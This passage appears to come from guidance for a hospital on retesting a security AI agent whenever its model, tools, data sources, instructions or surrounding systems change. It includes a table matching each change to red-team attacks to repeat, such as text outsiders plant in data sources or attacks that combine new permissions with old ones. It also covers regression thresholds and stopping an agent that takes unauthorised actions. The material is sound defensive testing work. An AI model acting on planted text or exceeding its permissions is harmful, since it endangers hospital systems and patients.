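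A test result applies to the system the hospital tested. Zhao and colleagues point out that old logs stop being representative if someone changes a tool, the software that runs the model, or the model itself while keeping its name. The hospital should ask its vendor for notice of such changes and for a way to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
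| New model or version | Recorded incidents, then the authorised team's attacks |
| New tool, connector or permission | Direct requests, then attacks that combine it with existing permissions |
| New data source | Attacks using text that outsiders could put there |
| New instructions for the agent | Recorded incidents |
| Update to the EDR, firewall or patch system | Direct requests |
| New clinical equipment or servers | Direct requests against stand-ins for them |
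| An incident or near miss | The same case, which then stays in the test set |

Replacing the model should not affect limits enforced outside it. Repeating the direct requests is still worthwhile because a script can do it in minutes.

*SoK* recommends comparing each new version with a saved baseline and rejecting it if any type of attack succeeds noticeably more often, for instance by more than two percentage points. Small tests cannot reliably measure such a small increase. In 160 trials, a rise from 1% to 3% would mean about five failures instead of two, which could easily be chance. But a limit in code should never fail, so if even one unauthorised action gets past it, the hospital should keep the agent from acting until it has found the cause.
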